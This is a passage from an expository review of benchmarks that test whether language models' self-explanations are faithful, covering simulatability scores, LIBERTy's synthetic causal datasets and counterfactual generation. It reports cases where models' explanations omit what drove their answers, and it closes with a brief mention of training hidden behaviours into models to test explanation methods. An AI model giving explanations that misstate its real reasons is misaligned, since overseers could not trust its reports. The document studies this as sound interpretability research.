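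*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline on Qwen3.6-27B. As in the original, a separate model describes each edit without being shown its effect, so that the wording can't reveal the answer. The paper uses only 10 responses per prompt, which saves money but raises the typical chance difference between batches from 13 to 22 percentage points for a behaviour that occurs half the time.

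CHIVE's prompts can be reused, as CEBaB's pairs can, but its labels describe one model's behaviour. Qwen may never make Gemma's mistake about randomNum, for example, so each new model to be explained needs its own investigations.

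## Can the changed inputs be found in real records?

Hospital archives contain pairs of patients whose records differ in only one or two details. Benchmark designers can use such a pair instead of editing a record, which avoids creating a medically impossible patient. Mayne and colleagues built their simulatability test of prose explanations on this idea. If a model's explanation of its verdict on the first patient is faithful, it should help an observer predict the model's verdict on the second.

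### From a table to a pair of questions

Six of the seven datasets are tables with 8 to 13 features per person. Each is used to predict a yes-or-no outcome: heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, an income above $50,000, an employee's departure or a customer's response to a bank's marketing. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

For each table, a program sorts the numbers into brackets, so that a patient's age becomes "between 40 and 50", and removes duplicate records. For each remaining record, it collects the neighbours, which are other records that differ in at most two features, and skips the record if it has fewer than ten. It then selects neighbours so that both true outcomes are included, such as patients with and without heart disease. A template turns each record into sentences. Mayne and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from each of the seven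 datasets.

One pair is two men between 40 and 50 with the same kind of chest pain. The first has normal cholesterol and blood pressure, while the second has borderline high cholesterol and high blood pressure. The explained model gives a verdict on each man. The observer, here called the predictor, is another language model. It predicts the verdict on the second man without the explanation and then with it. The score is the normalised gain in accuracy, which Mayne and colleagues call the normalized simulatability gain (NSG).

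If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. A rise from 0.94 to 0.96 also gives 0.33. When unaided accuracy is that high, small chance errors in the two accuracies can change the score a lot.

The two real men surely differed in many other ways, but the explained model receives only what the template includes, and the two texts are identical apart from the changed features. Matching restaurant reviews doesn't give this much control. The pairs also don't need people to write or check them. Testing a new model takes at most 14,000 answers from it and, with five predictors, 70,000 predictions.

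Of the 7,000 pairs, 2,000 don't come from real records, because the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas. The rule about ten neighbours excludes people with unusual combinations of features, whose cases may be the hardest to explain.

### How much the explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in January 2026. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest NSG and three larger models, with scores averaged over five predictors.

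| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

A small model had the highest score. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Scores also varied by dataset, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, so its explanations made the predictions worse.

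To test whether any plausible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less in the other four families. The drop was consistent across families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, between 88% and 95% of the gain remained, even though the replacement explanations came from models with no access to the explained model's workings. The two models may have had similar reasons for their answer, which would make the borrowed explanation partly accurate. Explanations may also help predictors for reasons largely unrelated to faithfulness.

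Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors are wrong even with it. The rate of such explanations ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is too strong for some of them, because the count includes cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway.

### Four men and four women

One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that swerving would create a new hazard for people outside the car. In the other version, the women are in the car and the men are crossing. The explanation applies equally well to this version, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two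 choices after citing a principle against actively causing harm. Both models' choices kill the four men in both versions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in a blog post about the paper that the explanations never mention gender.

Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be chance, though this is less likely when two models reverse in the same direction. The case also isn't representative of the other data. In the income records, changing race, sex or age did not make it more likely that all five predictors would be wrong, but changing education raised that risk by 60%.

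### Two changes at once

Mayne and colleagues have three complaints about the changed inputs in earlier tests:

- Most tests change only one concept at a time.
- Random word insertions and unrestricted edits by language models can be irrelevant or incoherent.
- If the changed input is too far from the original, predicting the answer takes outside knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply.

The second complaint is the best supported. Applying Matton and colleagues' one-concept edits to the employee records produced, in one case, an executive earning less than $3,000 a month. That combination doesn't occur in the data, so taking the changed inputs from real records would avoid it.

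They reduce the third problem without removing it. In one diabetes pair, the first woman has high insulin and high genetic risk, and the second has low insulin and low genetic risk. The explained model judged that the first woman did not have diabetes, partly because high insulin suggests that her body is still controlling her glucose. A predictor can't infer from this how the model would judge low insulin, which could mean a healthier patient or a failing pancreas. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, the NSG fell as Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three to five. The limit of two is therefore a compromise that affects the scores.

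Pairs found in real records can differ in more than one attribute. In one income pair, both people are women who work full-time as executive managers, but one is white and has never married, while the other is Black and divorced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted an income above $50,000 for the first woman and not for the second. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that affected the prediction. Anyone checking the model for racial bias would need to know whether that was race, marital status or the combination, and this pair isn't enough to tell.

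Two more records would separate the effects of race and marital status, one of a Black woman who has never married and one of a white woman who is divorced, with everything else the same. A real table may not contain these records, and writing them would mean editing again. The design also does not produce a concept effect for each feature, so it cannot supply the reference for a method that gives numerical scores.

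### One answer per question

Language models can give different answers to the same question, but this test records only one, whereas CHIVE measures a rate over 30 responses. To see how much this variation matters, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models and calculated the score of an imaginary predictor that always chooses the most likely answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has other causes.

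But chance could still account for many of the worst cases. Those ceilings, converted back to accuracy, mean that even the imaginary predictor would be wrong on about 6% of Qwen's answers and 3% of Gemma's. The five real predictors were all wrong on 7.4% of Qwen's answers and 6.2% of Gemma's. So some explanations that count as highly misleading may describe the model's usual behaviour correctly and fail because the model happened to give an unusual answer.

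Some explanations also can't be tested with a single answer. In another dilemma with equal deaths on both sides, GPT-5.2 explained that its choice was arbitrary, and testing that would require repeated answers to the same dilemma.

### The predictor's share of the score

The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. The table pools the results for all the explained models, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

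| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Normalization is meant to account for strong predictors having less room to improve, but their scores are still about ten points lower. The ranking of the explained models is more stable, with the five predictors agreeing at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. An NSG of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which predictors were used, but comparing two models with the same predictors is safer.

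Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Among pairs where the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35.4% without explanations and 18.2% with them. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of the explanations. But these false alarms fell by 17.2 points, while overall accuracy rose by only 10.9. If the explained models changed their answers in fewer than about 37% of the pairs, the explanations must have made gpt-oss-20b worse at spotting real changes. A useful control would be to give the predictors no explanations and tell them that they predict too many changes.

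Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a predictor can do well while hardly using the explanations. The models being explained were text classifiers. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had mislabelled, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four predictors, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern.

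Better explanations didn't always score higher, either. For a classifier that identifies people's professions, one explanation method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on that group of professions. Subtracting the unaided accuracy doesn't ensure that the predictor uses the explanation, so a small gain may reflect a poor explanation or a predictor that didn't use a good one.

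### Changing questions instead of records

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the two-phase test but varied how they changed the input. They used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which require facts the question doesn't state. Language models generated some of the changed questions, and others followed rules based on pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning. For example, "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?", and a question about a cheetah outrunning a car becomes one about outrunning a sports car.

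Explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. Of the changes to the input, replacing a key term usually gave the weaker predictor the largest gains, while changing words like "all" to "some" gave the stronger one some of its largest gains. So two benchmarks that use different predictors or different kinds of change could disagree about how useful the same explanations are.

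Hong and Roth also tested 28 people on GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be luck. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language models' larger gain may come partly from guessing more often, since they could apparently decline to guess, while the people had to guess every time. The language model's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time, so a benchmark that uses language models as predictors is a poor measure of how much explanations help human readers.

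### Beyond tables and yes-or-no answers

Other researchers have measured simulatability on tasks with more than two possible answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) applies NSG to multiple-choice questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses free-form answers and measures how closely the predicted wording matches the actual wording. Explanations that pointed to whole sentences helped its predictor most, while those that pointed to single words helped little or made its predictions worse.

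Longer outputs need a different measure, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event", and checked how many of them the model followed on a new input. GPT-4 Turbo followed 81% to 89% of the points in news summaries, depending on the type of explanation, and 51% to 59% in medical suggestions. These figures are not compared with what people would predict without an explanation, and most people would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway.

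Real pairs are still hard to find in text. A table lists the same few features for everyone, so a program can count the differences between two people, but two restaurant reviews or two legal questions have no such list. When Mayne and colleagues extended their test to written questions about social stereotypes, they had a language model write the changed versions and added an instruction to keep them possible. The NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below their scores on the main datasets. The subject may explain the lower scores, since scores on the moral dilemmas were also low, but the pairs also came from a different source.

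## What is gained by generating the texts from a known causal model?

Personal statements from job applicants don't come with a list of features that a program could compare. Benchmark builders can make up a list of concept values first and have a language model write a text from it, so they know every concept value behind the text. If equations produced the list, they also know which other values would have been different if one had changed.

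Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy in this way. GPT-4o wrote all of its texts, which are interviews with nurses, posts on a medical forum and personal statements by job applicants. To get a counterfactual, a program changes one concept value and recalculates the values that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the updated values instead of editing the original.

### Equations with recorded noise

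A structural causal model is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out. In the nurse interviews, for example, one equation assigns each nurse a department, D, from gender, G, race, R, and a noise term, ε_D:

$$D = \min\big(3,\ \max(0,\ \mathrm{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D))\big)$$

Every concept value is a whole number. G is 0 for women and 1 for men. R is 0 for African American, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for white and 3 for Asian nurses. The department is 0 for family practice, 1 for intensive care, 2 for psychiatry and 3 for emergency. The program draws ε_D at random from a bell curve centred on 0.2, rounds the sum and keeps the result between 0 and 3. It calculates causes before their effects and records every noise value.

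A structural counterfactual changes one variable and keeps all the noise values. Toker and colleagues take the procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, citing his paper *Structural counterfactuals* (2013). It has three steps:

- abduction: find the noise values behind the original
- action: set the chosen concept to its new value
- prediction: recalculate everything that depends on that concept, with the same noise

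With real people, abduction is the hard part. Suppose a Hispanic woman works in intensive care. Her sum without noise is 0.8, so we know only that her noise lies between −0.3 and 0.7. If she had been a man, the sum without noise would have been 1.3. Noise below 0.2 would have kept her in intensive care, and anything above that would have put her in psychiatry. The bell curve is centred on 0.2, so the two outcomes are equally likely, and even someone who knew every equation could not tell which would have happened. LIBERTy avoids this problem because its program saves the noise value used to generate each person.

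The text needs its own kind of noise. GPT-4o writes at temperature zero, so it always takes the most probable next token. On its own, this would produce one text for each list of concept values, and all the texts would tell much the same story. Toker and colleagues therefore add a persona and a template. The persona is a few facts about an invented person, such as a hobby or a reason for choosing a career. The template is the skeleton of a text, usually taken from a real one. The program picks both at random for the original text and reuses them for the counterfactual. GPT-4o receives the persona, the template and the concept values, but not the equations.

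### Letting the department change or holding it fixed

Another equation decides whether a nurse experiences no violence (0), verbal violence (1) or physical violence (2) at work:

$$Y = \min\big(2,\ \max(0,\ \mathrm{round}(s))\big), \qquad s = 0.8 + \frac{G+D}{2} - \frac{A+L+R+S+T}{5} + \varepsilon_Y$$

In the formula, s is the sum before rounding, and A, L, T and S are age, licence, tenure and seniority. Suppose a Hispanic woman in her late thirties is a registered nurse, has worked for 10 to 19 years and ranks as experienced staff, so race, age, licence, tenure and seniority are all 1. Suppose also that the department noise and the outcome noise are both 0.3. The table shows the effect of changing only her gender.

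| | Original | Gender changed | Gender changed, department held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0 (female) | 1 (male) | 1 (male) |
| Department before rounding | 1.1 | 1.6 | – |
| Department | 1 (intensive care) | 2 (psychiatry) | 1 (intensive care) |
| Outcome before rounding | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Outcome | 1 (verbal) | 2 (physical) | 1 (verbal) |

Licence and seniority also depend on gender in these equations. If their noise terms are 0.2 and 0, both stay at 1 for the man, so the department is the only mediator that changes.

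The middle column gives the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department. The outcome rises by one step. In the last column the program sets the department as well as the gender, and the outcome doesn't change. Statisticians call this kind of effect a controlled direct effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it as the average effect of a treatment with the mediator fixed at a value m:

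$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}\{Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)\}$$

The m in brackets matters. For the same nurse and the same noise, the effect of gender depends on which department the program fixes:

| Department held at | Outcome for a woman | Outcome for a man | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | none | verbal | 1 |
| Intensive care | verbal | verbal | 0 |
| Psychiatry | verbal | physical | 1 |
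| Emergency | physical | physical | 0 |

For this nurse, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect does not give the effect of the department. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) defines the natural indirect effect, following Pearl, as the change in outcome when the treatment stays fixed and only the mediator moves to the value it would have had under the other treatment. Here that means a woman in psychiatry, whose outcome in the second table is still verbal violence. Changing gender or department alone leaves the outcome the same, but changing both raises it by one step. Each change adds 0.5 to the sum, and because of the rounding it takes both to reach the next whole number.

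A total effect can also hide two effects that cancel. Ignoring the rounding, each step up in the race variable lowers the outcome by 0.2 directly and raises it by 0.2 through the department. The remaining effect comes from licence and seniority and is about half the size of each cancelling effect. An explanation that reported almost no total effect of race could be right and still tell a reader little about how race affects the outcome in these equations.

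LIBERTy's references are total effects. For the nurse above, GPT-4o writes an interview with a man in psychiatry, and the reference is the difference between the explained model's outputs for the two interviews. Neither interview states the outcome Y, because the explained model has to predict it. GPT-4o could instead write an interview with a man in intensive care to measure the effect of gender with the department fixed. CEBaB's reference mixes the two kinds of effect, whereas builders who have the causal model's equations can choose which kind to measure.

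Some of the explanation methods that LIBERTy scores estimate a fixed-mediator effect. Matching on concept values, for example, looks for texts in which the other concepts are the same, so for this nurse it would look for men in intensive care. Its estimate of that effect could be perfect and still differ from the reference.

### The three datasets

Each dataset has its own equations, with at least eight variables including the label.

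| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Concepts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | none, verbal, physical | gender, age, race, tenure, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis, influenza | dizziness, light sensitivity, facial pain, weakness, fever, congestion, headache | 932 | 311 |
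| CV screening | personal statement | not recommended, potential hire, recommended | gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 | 313 |

Toker and colleagues adapted the workplace violence graph from the Minnesota Nurses' Study, a 2004 survey of violence against nurses. The templates for this dataset are lists of interview questions in random order, with ten possible wordings for each question. For the other two datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstracted the templates from real texts: 1,310 Reddit posts by people seeking a diagnosis and 342 personal statements from a university admissions site. Gemini also wrote the personas.

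The disease dataset reverses the causal direction of the others. The disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease. The output of a classifier that predicts the disease from the post will still change, and the benchmark uses that change as the reference.

Every test text has about three counterfactuals, each with a different random change. The nurse data allow 56 changes, counting intensive care to psychiatry and psychiatry to intensive care as two. If the 1,317 nurse pairs are spread evenly, an estimate for any single change uses about 24 of them. The other two datasets have slightly fewer pairs per change.

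Generating more pairs takes little labour. The three datasets contain about 10,300 texts, none of them written by a person. Doubling the number of pairs would only require running the program and GPT-4o again, whereas CEBaB would need thousands of new edits and five people to check each one. Designing the equations and prompts for a new kind of document does take work, but that work doesn't grow with the number of texts.

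### How the explanation methods did

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three small models, DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o only instructions. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would explain a current model.

Most of the explanation methods they tested estimate an effect by comparing the original with another text. One has Gemini edit the original, with a prompt that names the mediators and confounders of the changed concept. Five others are forms of matching. They average over the three best matches and differ in what counts as similar:

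- Fine-tuned matching compares the internal representations of a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label.
- ConVecs compares predicted probabilities for all the concept values.
- Approx requires the other predicted concept values to be equal, with at most one exception.
- Sentence matching uses a general-purpose model of sentence similarity.
- Pre-trained matching uses DeBERTa without any training on the task.

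LEACE, the remaining method for single texts, erases a concept from a model's internal representation, much as INLP did in the CEBaB comparison. The table gives averages over the models and datasets. Lower error distance and higher order-faithfulness are better.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
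| Sentence matching | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Pre-trained matching | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuned matching is clearly ahead on average, but its lead depends on the model being explained:

| Explained model | Fine-tuned matching | ConVecs | Written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
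| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

These are error distances averaged over the three datasets. Fine-tuned matching searches with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and it does best by far when the explained model is also a DeBERTa trained that way. The two models probably treat the same texts as similar. The method's lead over ConVecs shrinks from 0.18 for DeBERTa to 0.04 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on the personal statements, Gemini's counterfactuals had the lowest error of any method (0.43, compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching), but fine-tuned matching ordered the effects slightly better.

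The order-faithfulness scores need a random-guessing baseline, which the published tables lack. If no two effects were ever exactly equal, random guessing would get half the signs right, and Gemini's 0.49 would be no better than that. For Llama on the disease data, Gemini's counterfactuals scored only 0.10, which random guessing would be unlikely to produce. Ties may explain the low score, because a difference of exactly zero on only one side presumably counts as a disagreement.

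Gemini could also have had a slightly better prompt. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the personal statements, reported that the one naming mediators and confounders worked best, and used it everywhere. But in their results, a prompt that lists all the concepts and leaves Gemini to identify which need adjusting had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). The difference is too small to change Gemini's place in the ranking.

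Global explanations rank the concepts by their importance over a whole dataset, and they are scored by the share of concept pairs they put in the right order. Averaged over the five models, fine-tuned matching scored 0.86 on the nurse data, 0.88 on the disease data and 0.78 on the personal statements, while ConVecs scored 0.83, 0.88 and 0.75. The nurse data have seven concepts and so only 21 pairs for each model. Over the five models, fine-tuned matching ordered 90 of the 105 pairs correctly and ConVecs 87. ConceptSHAP, the credit-sharing method from the CEBaB comparison, scored between 0.33 and 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

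Some of the mistakes concern the concepts that people most want explained. The three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's verdicts on personal statements were work experience, education and race. Fine-tuned matching and Gemini's counterfactuals both left race out of the top three. Matching gave education, work experience and age, and the counterfactuals gave education, work experience and socioeconomic status.

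Toker and colleagues conclude that the methods have substantial room for improvement. There is certainly some, but no method could reach an error of zero. The interview with the nurse shows that she works in intensive care, but her noise value can't be inferred from it, because the text depends only on the concept values, the persona and the template. Half of the women like her would have worked in psychiatry as men, and the other half would have stayed in intensive care. The best estimate therefore lies between the two effects and matches neither. Since the equations are known, one could calculate this unavoidable error by drawing many noise values that fit the same nurse and generating a counterfactual for each. Without that calculation, we can't tell how far 0.34 is from the best possible score.

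### Whether the texts contain the concepts

Neither a reader nor an explanation method can find a concept in a text if GPT-4o left it out. Thirteen graduates fluent in English checked 349 texts against their concept lists and marked every value that a text neither stated nor implied. They found 94.2% of the values on average, with 100% for the disease data, 97.9% for the nurses and only 84.7% for the personal statements. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive attributes more heavily. It would also be odd for applicants to state their race or socioeconomic status in a personal statement.

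Some of the missing values may have left traces in the texts. A DeBERTa classifier trained on 500 personal statements predicted 94.4% of their concept values correctly, so it may have used hints that the readers missed. It may also have inferred one concept from another, since these equations make education depend on age, for example.

The graduates also compared 312 original texts with their counterfactuals. They rated how likely it was that the same person had written both, the second in a parallel world where the concept had a different value. The average was 4.44 out of 5, with the personal statements again lowest at 4.07. Fluency and coherence averaged above 4.7. These scores show that the texts read well, but nobody compared them with real interviews and posts to check whether they resemble what nurses and patients write.

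### Does GPT-4o ignore race?

The pairs can also measure how strongly a model reacts to each concept, independently of any explanation. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the three class probabilities, so a score of 0 means no change and a score of 2 means that all the probability moved from one class to another. They report that the two models that were not trained on the data, particularly GPT-4o, react little to race, gender and age, and they suggest that this is because of the developers' later training against bias.

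The published scores support this only in part. These are the results for the nurse interviews:

| Model | Race | Gender | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.595 |
| T5 | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 1.308 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.227 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 1.203 |
| Effect in the equations | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 1.232 |

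Race affects GPT-4o more than it affects the other four models, and more than it affects the outcome in the equations. Gender and age affect GPT-4o less than they affect the trained models, which is consistent with the claim. Everything, including the department, affects Llama only weakly, so its low scores are not evidence of special training about demographics.

On the personal statements, GPT-4o reacts less than the three trained models to race, gender and age. It also reacts less to education and certificates, so its lower sensitivity isn't limited to demographic concepts.

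GPT-4o's score for race isn't evidence of racial bias either, because it is a total effect. Changing a nurse's race often changes the department too, and GPT-4o reacts very strongly to the department. Its score of 0.724 could come largely from nurses who moved to psychiatry or the emergency room. Testing this would require generating new interviews in which the race changes and the department stays the same. The existing scores don't show whether training has made GPT-4o indifferent to race itself.

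The version published in July 2026 keeps the claim. Its abstract states that proprietary language models show "markedly reduced sensitivity to demographic concepts", which Toker and colleagues again attribute to later training. GPT-4o was the only proprietary model in the January 2026 preprint, so the claim about proprietary "models" is based on a single model there.

An explanation has to describe the rule in the model, which can differ from the rule in the data, shown in the last row of the table. For the department, the equations give an effect of 1.232, but DeBERTa's reaction is 0.595, so a faithful explanation of DeBERTa should report 0.595. Toker and colleagues find that Qwen follows the equations most closely of the three trained models. This is true of the nurse data, where Qwen's scores are off by 0.10 on average and DeBERTa's by 0.23, but on the personal statements DeBERTa is somewhat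 closer, at 0.18 to Qwen's 0.22.

### How exact is the reference?

Toker and colleagues call the measured individual effect exact. The individual effect is an average over possible wordings, but at temperature zero only one wording is possible, so the average equals the difference for a single pair.

Random decoding would break this equality, because each text would also depend on GPT-4o's random token draws, which nobody records. The counterfactual would use new draws, so part of any difference between the two texts would be due to chance. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about games of chance. To say what would have happened after a different move, one must know whether the die would have landed the same way. Toker and colleagues report that with random decoding the counterfactual often tells an entirely new story, even when only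 one concept value in the prompt has changed. Generating many counterfactuals for each original and averaging over them is one remedy, but it takes several times as much computation.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but a model on a company's servers may still give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the sums inside a neural network, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which may vary with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text can then differ too. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o's output as deterministic and report no test of this. They could test it simply by generating each original twice from identical inputs and running the explained model on both copies. Any difference between the explained model's two outputs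 would be error in the reference. GPT-4o is also one of the explained models, so its own predictions need the same check.

Even perfect determinism would not keep the rest of the text the same. In one published pair, the applicant is a 41-year-old digital marketer with nine years of experience. Her socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, which in this case changes nothing else on her concept list. The original mentions her low socioeconomic background and says that she has persevered. The counterfactual says that her medium background has given her a strong work ethic, but it also adds that she has led teams, increased client engagement and built a proven track record. A screening model that rates her higher may be responding to the added leadership experience rather than to the change in status.

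In another pair, the program removes slight weakness from a patient's symptoms. GPT-4o drops the sentence about being more tired than usual, but adds that the patient finds it hard to keep up with her energetic niece and nephew, which suggests weakness again. In a third pair, the nurse changes from a man to a woman and the department from psychiatry to intensive care, the reverse of the worked example. The interviewer also asks some questions in a different order, and the nurse gives a different account of how she got her licence.

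In Toker and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the data, so the changes it makes when rewriting a text count as consequences of the intervention. The reference is exact in the sense that it measures what happens when the status on the list changes and GPT-4o writes the text again. But a reader who learns that socioeconomic status raised an applicant's rating will not assume that this effect includes a paragraph about leadership that GPT-4o happened to add. No explanation method could have predicted that paragraph from the original text, so on an individual text it counts as error even for a method that estimates the influence of status perfectly. In an average over many personas and templates, such accidental changes largely cancel out, unless GPT-4o regularly gives applicants from better-off families more accomplishments.

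### Keeping the random draws

A language model can sample at random and still produce a structural counterfactual if somebody keeps the random draws. Toker and colleagues mention two methods of this kind as alternatives to their own, one by Chatzi and colleagues (2025) and one by Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Ravfogel and colleagues rewrite the language model as a set of structural equations by means of the Gumbel-max trick. For each candidate token w, the program takes the logarithm of its probability, adds a random number g_w from a particular distribution, and chooses the token with the highest total:

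$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_w \big[\log p(w) + g_w\big]$$

This gives every token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling does, but the randomness is now a list of numbers that can be saved and reused, like the department noise.

Suppose that in a patient's post the model gives "energy" a probability of 0.60 and "confidence" 0.40, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. Adding each random number to the natural log of its word's probability gives −0.31 and −0.02, so the model writes "confidence", which has the higher total. If a symptom then changes and the probabilities shift to 0.65 and 0.35, the same random numbers give −0.23 and −0.15, and the model writes "confidence" again. With new random numbers, it would have written "energy" 65% of the time, and the two posts would then have differed because of the random numbers, not the symptom.

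Ravfogel and colleagues also developed a way to infer random numbers that fit a given text, which is abduction for language models. Their method therefore works even when nobody saved the original draws. They used it to examine common ways of intervening on a language model and found considerable unintended side effects on the text.

For a benchmark like LIBERTy, shared random numbers would allow more varied and less formulaic texts because the model would not have to run at temperature zero. They would reduce incidental changes in wording but not prevent them. Once a changed concept leads to one different word, the model is continuing a different text, and its later probabilities shift too. The method also needs the probabilities of all the candidate tokens. Researchers can get these, and control the rounding, if they run the model themselves, but a company that hosts a model may not supply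 the probabilities. Toker and colleagues did not try the method, so its effect on LIBERTy's scores is unknown.

### Equations that need not be true

LIBERTy's equations are invented. The 0.4 that race adds to a nurse's department, for example, isn't based on any survey, and treating race as a number from 0 to 3 makes little sense. Toker and colleagues argue that the causal model doesn't have to match the world, because faithfulness concerns only the explained model, even one that has learned relationships found only in synthetic data. The equations are needed to produce pairs of texts that differ in a known way, and the explained model's outputs supply the rest of the reference.

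The reply works for the reference. If a screening model rates the marketer higher after her status changes, the model reacted to the second text, even if no labour market follows the equations that produced that text. The reply works less well for ranking explanation methods. The matching methods choose their texts from the same artificial population, and the concept classifiers behind ConVecs and Approx were trained on 500 examples from it. In that population, every nurse answers the same seven questions and GPT-4o phrases all the answers. Real interviews leave questions out, and real people vary far more in how they write. Matching might find much worse candidates among real interviews, while a method that edits the original text would not need to search for any.

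Toker and colleagues add that synthetic data is becoming more representative because language models write a growing share of real text. That is plausible for personal statements, but an applicant who uses a chatbot is still describing a real career, in which education, age and experience are related in ways that nobody has written down as equations.

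## Can the right answer be planted in the data or built into the model?

Toker and colleagues wrote the equations behind LIBERTy's texts, but they still had to run the explained model on every pair because the equations don't show what the model relies on. Benchmark builders can avoid this step by controlling what the model relies on. They can alter the training data so that a single feature predicts the label, set the model's weights by hand, or train a hidden behaviour into a language model. They then check whether explanation methods find what they planted.

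### A mark that decides the label

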